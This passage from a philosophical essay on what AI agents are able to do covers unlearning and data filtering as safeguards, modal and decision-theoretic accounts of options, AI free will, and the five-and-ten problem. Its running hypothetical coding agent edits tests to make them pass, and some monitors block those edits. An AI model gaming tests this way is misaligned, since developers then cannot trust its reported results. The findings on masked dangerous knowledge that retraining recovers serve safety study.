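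O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did both in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on the full text and some after filtering out documents related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed 8 to 9% of documents. For comparison, they took a model trained on the full text and applied circuit breaking, a later round of training meant to scramble the model's internal processing of dangerous text. They tested the models on relatively harmless questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Since always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-choice test, they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

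Before any further training, the filtered and suppressed models performed about equally well as safeguards. The suppressed model scored slightly lower on multiple-choice questions, and the filtered models scored slightly lower when the researchers evaluated each answer without showing the alternatives. The two approaches differed under further training on relevant biology, which the filtered models substantially resisted through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, an improvement of more than tenfold over post-training safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues report that earlier safety training and similar methods had rarely lasted more than a few dozen steps.

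Their most informative result comes from training the models further on ordinary encyclopaedia articles with no special connection to biological threats. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The articles can hardly have taught the circuit-broken model the missing biology, so most of that knowledge must already have been in its weights, where circuit breaking had, in dispositional terms, masked it.

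Filtering removed the knowledge but left the models able to use it when someone supplied it. When the researchers provided a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well, whereas models with circuit breaking often did not. Combining the two methods gave wider protection, but no model resisted further training combined with supplied passages.

Another way to separate a model's behaviour from its hidden workings is to copy only the behaviour. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) trained a new model with random weights to imitate one that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to make a finished model lose particular knowledge. It then compared how fast the original, the copy and a model trained on filtered data relearned the missing skill, and found that copying made the unlearning more robust. This would be expected if unlearning leaves a skill in the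 weights but keeps it from affecting the outputs, because the copy learns only from outputs. O'Brien and colleagues describe this work as a proof of concept, with models of at most 500 million parameters.

A newer study, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), suggests that fast recovery is weaker evidence of a mask. Glarou and Jaggi trained models of four sizes from scratch, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered out the most medical fifth of the training text. For some models, they also suppressed medical knowledge during training by following every 50 ordinary steps with one that made the model worse at predicting medical text. For others, they applied unlearning after the filtered training. They then counted how many tokens of biomedical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

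| Parameters (millions) | Filtering alone (million tokens) | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

The largest filtered model caught up after about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. It probably did not learn medicine from so little text. Some medical knowledge probably got past the filter, and a model can also improve at predicting biomedical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues used larger models and tested them on factual questions, which may explain why their filtered models resisted retraining for so much longer. An evaluator cannot infer from quick recovery alone that a skill was masked, because here a model trained without most of the medical text also recovered quickly.

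A low score before further training is also a poor guide to how much training a model needs to gain a skill. At the largest size, the model that underwent unlearning scored lowest on medical questions, yet it needed only about one and a half times as much text to catch up as the model with filtering alone did. The unlearned model had also missed the filtered material, so this does not directly compare suppressed knowledge with absent knowledge. Suppression during training raised the requirement about twentyfold, to 2.09 million tokens, but that was still only 0.01% of what the model had seen in its original training.

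Turyn argues that masks come in degrees, as bubble wrap can be thick or thin. The number of tokens needed to recover a skill seems to measure the thickness of its mask, but only if the model already has the skill. A child who could learn French in a year does not have a masked ability to speak it, and almost any model could acquire almost any textbook knowledge with enough training. The evidence so far suggests that safety training and unlearning mostly mask skills, while careful filtering can keep a model from acquiring knowledge in the first place. A developer about to release weights that anyone can modify mainly needs to know how much training it would take to produce the skill, whether that training would uncover it or teach it.

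### One set of weights, a hundred runs

The hypothetical coding agent has the same weights in all 100 runs, so on the dispositional account it has the same general abilities in all of them. Either it had the ability to repair the software throughout and something masked that ability in the six failures, or it lacked the ability throughout and the two successes were luck.

The agent's two successes in eight attempts are its track record on a single fault, whereas Jaster's success rate also covers attempts it never made. The developer could look for a mask by checking whether the scaffold cut the six failed attempts short or withheld a file they needed. If the agent succeeds once it has more time or the missing file, it already had the ability, because its weights have not changed. If it succeeds only after further training on repairs, the training may have created the ability. Until the developer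 has checked, the agent is not credited with the ability to repair this software, just as on the conditional account.

The agent has the ability to edit the tests and to write an honest report of failure, even in the runs where it did neither. A monitor that blocks every edit doesn't change the agent's weights, so a list of its capabilities should still include editing the tests. But with the monitor in place, whether an edit goes through is not up to the agent, just as saving the patient was not up to the handcuffed paramedic. Anyone listing the agent's options for that run has to hold the monitor fixed along with the weights.

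## The modal account: what is possible given the facts held fixed

On the modal account, whether an agent can do something always depends on which facts are held fixed. For example, a coding agent whose edits are blocked by a monitor can edit the tests if only its training and permissions are held fixed, but not if the monitor is held fixed too. David Lewis (1976), in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, held that something can happen if it is compatible with certain facts, and that the context usually settles which facts.

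Lewis's example was speaking Finnish. An ape can't do it, because of its larynx and nervous system. Lewis's own larynx and nervous system allowed it, but he had never learned the language. "Lewis can speak Finnish" is therefore true relative to the facts about his anatomy and false relative to a larger set of facts that includes his lack of training.

Philosophers usually put this in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. S can do A if and only if S does A in at least one possible world where the chosen facts hold. Holding more facts fixed may exclude some worlds and so reduce what S can do. The conditional account is arguably a special case, in which the only worlds that count are those where S tries to do A and everything else is as close as possible to how it actually is.

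The linguist Angelika Kratzer developed the same idea into a general theory of words such as "can" and "must". The theory covers general and specific abilities with one rule. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jane can ride her bike given her constitution, but not given that someone has stolen it.

This works well for sentences, but it is harder to accept that what Jane is able to do depends on a speaker's interests. James Van Cleve complained that, on Lewis's view, whether a man threatened by a crocodile can escape has an answer only relative to a chosen set of facts. The complaint matters less to an evaluator, who can state which facts the purpose of the evaluation requires. Lewis thought either choice of facts could be reasonable if one applied it consistently. An evaluator would be inconsistent if they ignored the monitor when listing what an agent could have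 done but counted it when deciding whether the agent was to blame.

Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, objects that compatibility is too easily satisfied if it means only the absence of a contradiction. No law of logic stops an ape from speaking Finnish. Garrett's speaking Finnish is also compatible with Donald Trump's being President, but that doesn't give anyone the ability to speak it. Holding the laws of nature fixed as well would rule out the ape's speaking Finnish. The Trump example suggests that the facts held fixed must include everything that bears on the task. Someone who held fixed only the coding agent's file permissions would conclude that it could write any program that fits on the disk.

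The facts held fixed must not include whether the agent did the act in question. Lewis was not going to vote Republican in the autumn of 1976, and a fatalist might say that he couldn't, because it was already true in 1548 that he wouldn't. Lewis replied that this is a fact about the future disguised as a fact about the past. In Garrett's plainer example, a garden gate stood open all day on 1 May 1921. It follows that nobody closed it, but not that a passer-by was unable to. Likewise, a log showing that the coding agent edited the tests is not evidence that it could not have done something else.

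### Kenny's darts and cards

Anthony Kenny argued in 1975 that ability cannot be a kind of possibility because it breaks the rules of possibility. If ◇A means "it is possible that A", two of those rules are:

1. If A, then ◇A.
2. If ◇(A or B), then ◇A or ◇B.

Kenny objected to the first by observing that a hopeless darts player may hit the bull once in a lifetime without having the ability to hit it. He objected to the second by pointing out that he could pick a card that was either red or black on request, since every card is one or the other, but could not pick a red card on request, nor a black card on request.

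The dart throw has a fairly simple answer. K, the weakest standard logic of possibility, lacks the first rule because the actual world need not be among the worlds that count. One could also keep the rule and say that the player had only what Mele calls the simple ability to hit the bull.

The cards are more troublesome, because K includes the second rule. Suppose that Kenny picks a red or black card in some world that counts. In that world the card is either red or black, so on the modal account he is either able to pick a red card or able to pick a black one. The argument holds whichever facts are fixed, so choosing them more carefully can't help.

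Mark Brown's reply, from 1988, was to use sets of worlds. S can do A if and only if some set of worlds is open to S in every one of which S does A. When Kenny reaches for a card, he opens up a set of worlds, in some of which the card is red and in the rest black. He picks a red or black card in all of them, but no set open to him contains only red cards. The darts player's throw also opens a set of worlds, and most of them contain a miss. (The conditional account can handle the cards too. If Kenny tried to pick a card, he would pick a red or a black one, but it is not true that he would pick a red one, nor that he would pick a black one.)

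Brown's version needs an account of what makes a set of worlds open to an agent. Schwarz doubts that any list of fixed facts can ensure that an action is under the agent's control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that restricting the worlds to those "within S's power" uses the notion of ability to explain ability.

### Alternatives for a system that always gives the same output

An engineer can set a language model to pick the highest-scoring token every time. Leaving aside small numerical differences between computers, the same input then always produces the same output. If the code, weights and exact input are held fixed, the option set contains only one possible action. Random sampling would add possible actions, though it is doubtful that a random draw amounts to a choice.

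List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that even a deterministic system may have real alternatives. He defines free will by three conditions. The system must act towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires ("intentional agency"), it must sometimes have more than one course of action to choose from ("alternative possibilities"), and those states must make the difference to what it does ("causal control"). Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, List proposes to check each condition by asking whether we can explain the system's behaviour better by assuming that the system meets it. He treats a good explanation as evidence that the system really has these capacities, just as the success of theories of gravity is evidence that gravity exists.

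Some people dispute that language models have intentional agency, because a model may contradict itself when someone rewords a question. In reply, List cites an argument by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that an accurate picture of the world would help a model predict text, so training may well produce one. He also cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found individual units inside language models that reliably encode places and dates.

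List illustrates causal control with the example of raising an arm to vote. He would not have raised it without the intention to vote yes, and with that intention he would have raised it even in slightly different circumstances. A description of every neuron in his brain is too detailed to pick out what made the difference. An AI system likewise has causal control if its actions vary systematically with its goals and its representations of the world.

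The argument for alternatives starts from how we explain what agents do. An economist who explains a purchase assumes that the buyer had several options, compared them against some goal and chose one on that basis. People often ask the same kind of question about AI systems, such as why a self-driving car drove through a junction rather than stopping. List concludes that anyone who explains a system's behaviour as that of an agent has already assumed that the system has alternatives.

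To reconcile this with deterministic code, List distinguishes levels of description. A micro-level description of a computer gives the exact state of its logic gates, while a macro-level description gives the system's goals, what it represents as true and its situation in broad terms. Many micro-states fit the same macro-state, and they may lead to different results.

Suppose the coding agent runs without randomness, and it edits the tests if its prompt ends with a blank line but attempts a repair otherwise. Each exact input has one output. But a description of what the developer asked for, what the agent has found out and what its goal is would not mention blank lines, so it fits both cases. Both actions are possible relative to that description.

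List does not think a choice has to be unpredictable. His friends can predict that he will order a drink without alcohol, and the choice is still his. He also does not think that every program that compares options makes choices. We can adequately explain a chess computer as following a rule that takes each position to the next, and a thermostat as a simple mechanical device, so he sees no reason to attribute choice to either. He thinks talk of choice is justified when a system is too complex for this kind of explanation to be feasible in practice. This criterion is awkward because a language model's weights also define a rule from inputs to outputs, though one far too long for anybody to use. A system could then lose its alternatives merely because we got better at explaining it.

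Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, draws on Dennett and List to argue that agents combining a language model with memory, planning and the means to act have "functional free will". His cases are Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and an imaginary killer drone. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he holds that to understand and predict such agents we have to assume they have free will, and that this applies broadly to current agents built on language models. In *Does AI have free will?*, ZME Science's interview with Martela, having alternatives means having internal mechanisms, such as deliberation and foresight, that allow for more than one real option, and does not require escaping causality.

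### The objection from the fixed past

The main objection to both arguments is that the extra possibilities appear only because the macro-level description leaves something out. *No Easy Compatibilism* (Cyr and Gilley, 2025) begins with Peter van Inwagen's Consequence Argument. If determinism is true, the distant past and the laws of nature together imply everything that anyone does. Nobody has a choice about the past or the laws, so in that case nobody has a choice about what they do.

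Cyr and Gilley imagine a video game in which two different strings of code could produce the same scene on the screen, but each string always leads to its own ending. The game is running only one of them, so only one ending was ever available, though a player who doesn't know which string is running may believe both are possible. They describe this appearance of alternatives as merely a limit on what we know. The coding agent is in the same position, since its prompt either did or did not end with a blank line.

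List has replied that the Consequence Argument mixes two levels by asking whether agents have a choice about facts of physics. Cyr and Gilley see nothing wrong with that question, since someone who presses a button may well have a choice about whether there is an electron in a particle collider. They conclude that List needs to give a reason for holding fewer facts fixed. Gebharter (2019) reaches a similar result in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, using a simple probabilistic model and List's own assumptions to derive from physical determinism that agents cannot do otherwise.

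Knowles (2025), in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, gives the kind of reason Cyr and Gilley ask for, although he rejects List's choice of which facts to hold fixed. Possibility given the entire past and all the laws is only one restricted kind of possibility, and Knowles argues that it is no more real than the others. Holding more facts fixed narrows what is possible until only what actually happens remains. He accepts that anyone who leaves facts out must give a reason, and that ignorance is not a good enough one, because freedom should not disappear when we learn more.

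His reason comes from how we predict choices. To work out which ice cream Freddy will buy, we first list the flavours the van sells, then use Freddy's tastes to predict which he will choose. His tastes explain only which of his options he takes. List holds all macro-level facts fixed, including tastes, so on List's view Freddy's tastes would already have helped determine which flavours were options. List also does not hold any micro-level facts fixed, but whether someone can bend a piece of shiny metal with their teeth may depend on whether its atoms are gold.

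Knowles proposes to hold fixed everything outside the agent's will and leave the will unspecified. The will includes desires, values, character and intentions, but not running speed or quickness at mathematics, which stay fixed. This also explains why having no alternative is an excuse. A person may be cleared of blame because anyone in their circumstances would have done the same, but not because anyone exactly like them in those circumstances would have. Kratzer similarly pointed out that a judge who asks whether a murderer could have acted otherwise does not mean to hold every aspect of the crime fixed.

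Knowles's proposal is the better of the two as a guide to an AI system's options. If we hold fixed the files, the scaffold and the model's skills but not its inclinations, even a deterministic model has alternatives, and learning about the blank line does not remove them. However, skills and inclinations are both in the weights, and separating them takes experiments. A rough way to start is to distinguish, as Harding and Sharadin do, how often a model attempts a task from how often its attempts succeed.

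Knowles admits that his test is not sufficient for freedom. If a chemical reaction in outer space is equally likely to go either way, both results are compatible with everything outside my will, and I still have no choice between them. As in Kenny's card example, I have no control over which result occurs.

### Strategies that guarantee a result

Computer scientists have a precise way to add control to possibility. In 1997 Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman introduced alternating-time temporal logic, a formal language for systems in which several agents act at once. At each step every agent picks an action, and the actions together determine the next state. A strategy is a rule that gives an agent an action for every state it might reach. The central definition is:

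⟨⟨a⟩⟩φ is true in a state q if and only if agent a has a strategy such that φ holds in every course of events that starts in q and in which a follows that strategy.

In words, a can secure φ whatever the others do. Treating chance as another player extends this to dice and shuffled cards. Each strategy picks out a set of possible futures, so the definition gives Brown's "open to an agent" a meaning. Kenny has a strategy that guarantees a red or black card and none that guarantees a red one. (Some researchers also define responsibility for an outcome through the strategies an agent had for preventing it.)

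The same definition applies to groups. If the group contains every agent, including chance, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩φ means only that φ is possible. If the group is empty, it means that φ is inevitable. The simple modal account requires just one suitable world, so under it a single agent can do whatever it could achieve if everyone else and chance cooperated. The darts player therefore seems able to hit the bull.

Suppose an agent has to open a safe. It knows the code is 1, 2 or 3, but not which, and one wrong number locks the safe permanently.

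| Strategy | If the code is 1 | If the code is 2 | If the code is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dial the right code, whatever it is | Opens | Opens | Opens |
| Dial 1 | Opens | Locks | Locks |
| Dial 2 | Locks | Opens | Locks |
| Dial 3 | Locks | Locks | Opens |

The basic version of the logic assumes that agents always know the full state, so dialling the right code counts as a strategy and the agent can open the safe. But to follow that strategy, the agent would have to act differently in three situations that look the same to it. Later versions therefore allow only uniform strategies, which prescribe the same action in any two situations that the agent cannot tell apart. The three strategies that always dial the same number are uniform, but none of them opens the safe for every possible code.

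Uniformity alone doesn't exclude luck. If the code is 2, "dial 2" is a uniform strategy that opens the safe, although the agent has no reason to prefer it. A stricter definition requires one uniform strategy that succeeds in every situation the agent cannot rule out. The agent knows that some number opens the safe, but no single number works for every possible code. Lizzie, who may press one of a hundred buttons, is in the same position.

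Small changes to the example affect what the agent can do. If the code is written on a note in a drawer, the agent can read the note and then dial, which is a uniform strategy because the three situations look different once it has read the note. If wrong numbers do no harm, it can dial 1, 2 and 3 in turn, as long as it remembers what it has tried. Without memory, it faces the same closed safe each time, so a uniform strategy would make it keep dialing the same number. Similarly, a scaffold that erased a coding agent's record after every failed repair could make it keep trying the same repair.

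This definition of ability is too strict for most skills, since a golfer who sinks 99 easy putts in 100 has no strategy that guarantees the next one. Probabilistic versions of the logic relax this by requiring success only with a chosen probability. The definition is also too generous, because a strategy can exist without the agent being able to work it out. Suppose the code is the smaller prime factor of a 600-digit number engraved on the door. Different codes go with different engravings, so the agent can tell the situations apart. A uniform strategy for opening the safe therefore exists, but an agent that can't factor the number still can't open it.

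### What the coding agent could have done

Repairing the software is much like opening the engraved safe. The right edit depends only on text the coding agent can read, so some uniform strategy is certain to produce it. If the existence of such a strategy were enough, the agent would be able to fix nearly any program it could read. The developer also has to hold the agent's skill fixed, as Knowles's rule requires, and count only strategies the agent is skilled enough to carry out. The modal account does not provide a measure of that skill, so the developer has to take it from the record of attempts. The agent succeeded in two of eight attempts, which is far short of a guarantee.

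The agent's regret in the 90 runs where it edited the tests depends heavily on which facts are held fixed. The outcomes have the same values as before (1 for a repair, 0.4 for an honest report and 0 for everything else).

| Facts held fixed | What counts as an option | Regret in each of the 90 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the random draws | Only what the agent did | 0 |
| The model, scaffold and software, but not the draws | Anything with some chance of happening, including a repair | 1 |
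| The agent's skills, the scaffold and the software, but not its inclinations | Anything that the agent has the skill to guarantee | 0.4 |

If the random draws are held fixed, no system could have done better than it did, so regret can't distinguish a good agent from a bad one. If only the draws are left open, regret includes the agent's failure to get lucky draws. The third choice of facts is the one to use. It gives the agent three options: edit the tests, attempt a repair, or stop and report. Those options would be the same even if the developer turned off random sampling and the agent then edited the tests in all 100 runs.

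## The decision-theoretic account: what the system's own decision can settle

A walker considers eating a berry from a shrub. The berries are blueberries, but for all the walker knows they could be poisonous tutsan berries. Schwarz uses this case to show that a theory of choice cannot simply list the acts an agent is able to perform. The walker is able to eat a blueberry, since any berry from this shrub is one, but a sensible list of the walker's options would leave out "eat a blueberry".

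A small calculation shows why. According to standard decision theory, a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. This is the average value of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each outcome is if it takes the option:

EU(A) = the sum, over all outcomes O, of U(O) × P(O given A).

Suppose the walker is 90% sure the berries are blueberries, and values eating a blueberry at 1, poisoning at −50 and walking on at 0. "Eat a berry" is then worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 50 = −4.1, so the walker should walk on. But "eat a blueberry" is worth 1, because blueberries aren't poisonous. If eating a blueberry were an option, it would beat walking on even for someone nearly sure the berries were poisonous.

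Schwarz therefore distinguishes an agent's objective options, which are the acts it can perform, from its subjective options, which are those acts described without information the agent lacks. In decision theory, an agent's knowledge affects every option, whereas on the earlier accounts it mattered mainly in special cases, such as the safe with an unknown code.

### Lewis and the light switch

In 1981 David Lewis defined an agent's options as a partition (a division of the possibilities into regions that do not overlap). The agent can bring about any one of these regions at will, but nothing more specific. Brian Hedden quotes this definition in *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (2012) and takes it to count everything an agent is able to do as an option. In a blog post, *What are our options? (again)*, Schwarz replies that Hedden has misread Lewis, and that the definition actually counts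 too few things as options.

Bob is standing in front of a button. He suspects that it is a light switch, and he is right.

| | The button is a light switch | The button is something else |
|---|---|---|
| Bob presses it | Region 1 | Region 2 |
| Bob does not press it | Region 3 | Region 4 |

Bob can turn on the light (region 1) by pressing the button. If region 1 were an option, region 3 would be one too, since Bob can also leave the light switch alone. At least one further option would then have to cover regions 2 and 4, but Bob can't bring those about, because the button is in fact a light switch. So turning on the light is not an option, which is the right result. Unfortunately, Lewis's definition also rules out pressing the button (regions 1 and 2 together), which leaves Bob with no options. Pressing the button is ruled out because Bob can do something more specific, namely press a button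 that is a light switch.

Schwarz had once suggested a repair, roughly that an option should not imply anything the agent is unsure of unless the agent could make it either true or false. This excludes turning on the light, since Bob cannot change what kind of button it is. But it allows a strange pair of options, "press the button if and only if it is a light switch" (regions 1 and 4) and its opposite (regions 2 and 3). Schwarz concluded that the repair was too weak.

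### Three conditions and a demand for certainty

In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz starts from three conditions that connect subjective options with what the agent can do:

- **Ability.** Something is an option only if some decision available to the agent would make it true.
- **Cover.** For anything the agent can make true, there is an option that would make it true if the agent chose it.
- **Maximality.** No option is a less specific version of another option.

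Without Ability, a hiker's options at a junction might include flying, and the theory could imply that the hiker is irrational for staying on the ground. Without Cover, the options might omit the left-hand path. Maximality stops "raise a hand" from counting as a third option alongside "raise the left hand" and "raise the right hand".

These conditions do not exclude eating a blueberry, so Schwarz considers a stricter one. An agent that decides to do something normally takes the matter as settled, and standard models in artificial intelligence treat the agent as certain of the option it has chosen. This suggests counting something as an option only if deciding on it would be enough to make a rational agent certain of it. The walker could not become certain of eating a blueberry by deciding to. Neither could someone who has two berries, one of each kind, and cannot tell them apart, because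 that person knows that one of the available choices is eating the blueberry but not which one.

The demand for certainty conflicts with Cover. Richard Jeffrey described an experienced marksman who adjusts his posture to the wind and the quality of his rifle. The marksman is in effect choosing between thousands of slightly different settings of his joints, and Cover requires an option for each. But he can't become certain of a description that picks out just one setting, because he doesn't know the exact angles and "aim at the target" fits thousands of settings.

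Certainty is hard to get even when there are few options. Someone who decides to raise an arm cannot completely rule out that the arm's muscles have just stopped working. Ability raises a related problem. What an agent can do usually depends on facts outside it, but the theory is supposed to judge the agent from its own perspective.

### Options as decisions

Hedden's solution is to count only decisions as options. In one example, a hiker named Jane comes to a fast, thigh-deep creek. She is able to ford it, and doing so would be best, but she seriously doubts that she can. Hedden thinks it would be bizarre to call her irrational for turning back. Jane might also have a twin with the same beliefs and desires who is not able to ford the creek. If fording were an option only for Jane, the theory could imply that the two should act differently, even though they have no way of telling their situations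 apart.

Hedden concludes that an option must be something the agent is able to do, believes it is able to do, and shares with any agent who has the same beliefs and desires. Overt acts such as fording a creek may not meet these conditions, but Hedden argues that decisions do, and that an agent's options are therefore the mutually exclusive decisions it is able to make at that moment. Mullen (2018) defends a similar view in *Options for Decision Theory*, where options are typically decisions the agent is certain it can make.

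The change affects what agents should do. Suppose you would rather stay at home than go to church tomorrow, but you believe God punishes people who decide to skip church and spares those who oversleep. If the option is "stay at home", the chance that you stay at home by oversleeping raises its expected utility. If the option is "decide to stay at home", its expected utility includes the full punishment, because you can't decide to oversleep by accident.

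Schwarz thinks that Hedden's view is on the right track but does not go far enough. The marksman may decide to shoot at the target, but he does not decide on a set of angles in any sense that he could report. People can also be unsure what they have decided, or whether they have the willpower to decide it. (Hidden interveners who could block the decision itself are a further difficulty, to which Hedden replies that the demands of rationality don't apply to an agent in that position.)

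### Jeffrey's gambles and Schwarz's labels

Jeffrey dropped the demand for certainty. On his later view, choosing means assigning probabilities to several things one might end up doing, and the option is that assignment. Someone who decides to eat a berry is choosing a gamble among eating a blueberry, eating a tutsan berry and perhaps not managing to eat anything.

Schwarz finds this insightful but asks where the probabilities come from. Suppose a robot can send its motors a command that normally moves it left. The command always works on a dry floor and works half the time on a slippery one. If the robot thinks there is a 40% chance that the floor is slippery, its option is to move left with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If it learns that the floor is slippery, the option changes to moving left with probability 0.5. An engineer could program this formula in, but the robot should be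 able to learn for itself when the command works. To do that, it must represent the command separately from the movement.

Schwarz's own solution gives each internal state that can control the agent's behaviour a label, such as X, in the agent's system of beliefs. These labels are the agent's options. X logically implies nothing about the world, so it does not mean "I move left" or "I send current down the red wire". But the agent has beliefs about what is likely to happen if it chooses X, and it revises them as it sees the results.

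The labels satisfy most of the conditions. There can be as many of them as the marksman needs, and no label implies another. When the agent chooses X, it can be certain of X without being certain of anything about its arms or the floor. The ability condition is harder to satisfy, because something might prevent the agent from entering the control state. Schwarz sets such cases aside as falling outside decision theory. In practice, ordinary descriptions are usually good enough. "Eat a berry" is adequate for the walker, because the exact way of picking it hardly matters.

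AI researchers already represent options in roughly this way, and the approach suits an agent built on a language model. The agent's decision settles what text it sends to the scaffold. The agent can send a command to write to a file, as the robot can send a command to its motors, but whether the file changes also depends on permissions, disk space and any monitor.

In *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz adds that we assess options by looking forward from a choice, not back to its causes. Jack can get to town by bus for £2 or by chauffeured limousine for £2,000. He would take the limousine only if he were immensely rich, but that is no reason to take it, because taking it would not make him rich. We treat the choice as an intervention from outside the chain of causes, even though we know it has causes. Schwarz suggests that designers should build robots to reason about their own choices in the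 same way. Otherwise a robot might choose an act because of the past circumstances that usually lead to it.

### Maier's reversal

The previous accounts set out to explain options in terms of something else, such as trying or possibility. In *Options and Agency* (2022), John Maier takes options as basic and explains ability through them. On his account, being able to do something means having an option, or a certain pattern of options. Maier accepts only two general principles about options. If A is an option for an agent, it is possible that the agent does A, and if the agent did A, then A was an option for it.

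Maier denies that everything possible is an option. A darts player may have the option of hitting the board without having the option of hitting any particular point on it. Kikkert and Vetter (2024), in *‘Options and Agency’ by John T. Maier*, object that this is hard to reconcile with the second principle. The dart lands on some exact point, so the principle implies that hitting that point was already an option, though the player could never have sensibly deliberated about it. They also ask why Maier explains ability through options when options seem no less puzzling.

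Maier's idea of a pattern fits the way evaluators infer general skills from behaviour in many situations. But an evaluator who treats options as basic still needs a way to list them. The second principle doesn't help, because it would count "repair the software" as an option for the coding agent in the two runs where the repair worked, even if it worked by luck.

A conference abstract from 2026, *Options as mentalia*, goes further in the subjective direction. It defines options as mental representations of courses of behaviour that the agent takes to be feasible for itself. Someone choosing a restaurant, for example, does not choose among places they have never heard of. The definition is plausible as psychology but too lenient for judging conduct, because an agent that never considered stopping would not have had the option to stop. By thinking less, an agent could therefore have fewer options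 that it might regret not taking.

### The five-and-ten problem

All of these views assume that the agent can compare what would happen under each of its options. That becomes difficult if the agent can work out in advance which one it will choose. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) illustrate this in *Embedded Agency* with an agent that cares only about money and has to choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill.

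Suppose first that the agent knows its own code and has worked out that it will take the $5. To find the expected utility of taking the $10, it needs the probability of each outcome given that it takes the $10. By definition,

P(outcome given action) = P(outcome and action) ÷ P(action).

The agent is certain that it won't take the $10, so both numbers on the right are 0. Zero divided by zero is undefined, so the formula does not rank taking the $10 against taking the $5. Standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so an ideal reasoner that runs on deterministic code and knows its code and inputs will always know its own action.

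An agent that uses proofs can do worse than one that uses probabilities. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. The program receives whatever amount it takes. With enough time to search, it always takes the $5, although one would expect it to find no such proof and take the $10.

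The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. It holds that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that P is provable. Given enough time, the program will find a proof.
2. Since 5 is greater than 0, the program takes the $5.
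3. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. It does not take the $10. In logic, an "if" statement whose first part is false counts as true whatever its second part is, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The program's proof system can carry out this reasoning itself.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The program finds the proof and takes the $5.

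The program rejects the $10 because it has proved that if it takes the $10, it will get nothing. That statement is true only because the program rejects the $10. The proof is valid, so the program has not made an ordinary mistake, and giving it more time would not help.

An agent's uncertainty about whether its hardware will work often doesn't help either. The agent might be almost certain that it will go left, and believe that it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Going right then has a definite but very low expected utility, because the agent evaluates it by assuming its circuits are damaged. This is the same mistake as thinking that Jack would be rich if he took the limousine.

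### Forced exploration

One fix is to make the agent take each action occasionally. If it takes the $10 at random in 1% of rounds and gets $10 each time, the probability of getting $10 given that it takes the $10 is 0.01 ÷ 0.01 = 1, so it learns that taking the $10 pays $10. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing about the others.

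The blog post *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes the "chicken rule" as the equivalent for agents that use proofs. An agent that follows the rule takes any action that it proves it will not take, so if its reasoning is consistent, it never finds such a proof. Another post, *two issues with playing chicken with the universe*, argues that the agent might still reach a false conclusion about the $10 by proving things about what accompanies its choice, such as which sum it will imagine just before choosing. If the agent then inferred its choice from those facts, the rule would apply again, so the objection probably depends on the order in which the agent finds its proofs.

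Exploration has a deeper limit, because acting at random can have different results from acting predictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a job as a security guard whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A single random theft might go unpunished, since the interviewer could not foresee it or might dismiss it as an anomaly, but the interviewer would reject an applicant with a settled habit of stealing. An agent that learned about theft from its random experiments would therefore overestimate the value of stealing.

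### Supposing that one's algorithm had a different output

The security guard's case resembles Newcomb's problem, which *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) describes. An agent always gets the contents of box 1 and may also take box 2, which contains a small sum. A highly accurate predictor has put a large sum in box 1 if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only box 1. The prediction has already been made, so taking both boxes always adds the small sum. But agents that take both usually find box 1 empty. If the sums are $1,000,000 and $1,000 and the predictor is right 99% of the time, agents that take only box 1 average $990,000, and those that take both average $11,000.

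In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory, in which an agent asks what would happen if its decision algorithm produced a particular output. If the predictor runs the same algorithm, a different output would have changed the prediction as well as the choice, so the agent should take only box 1. In the five-and-ten problem, such an agent would suppose that its algorithm returned "take the $10" and work out that it would then receive $10.

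If the algorithm in fact returns "take the $5", that is a mathematical fact, and supposing that it returns something else is a contradiction, like supposing that 7 is even. Anything follows from a contradiction, which is how the program proved that it would get nothing for taking the $10. A theory of logical counterfactuals would specify which other mathematical facts to keep and which to give up when supposing something logically impossible. It would also need to cover agents that are similar but not identical. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent's "logical control" over such an agent should fall quickly as the two become less alike, but they leave open how to calculate it. Garrabrant conjectured that proof lengths could identify the right counterfactuals, and *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a counterexample.

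### Choosing a whole policy

Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent follows the policy it would have committed to before seeing its evidence, rather than picking an action after seeing it.

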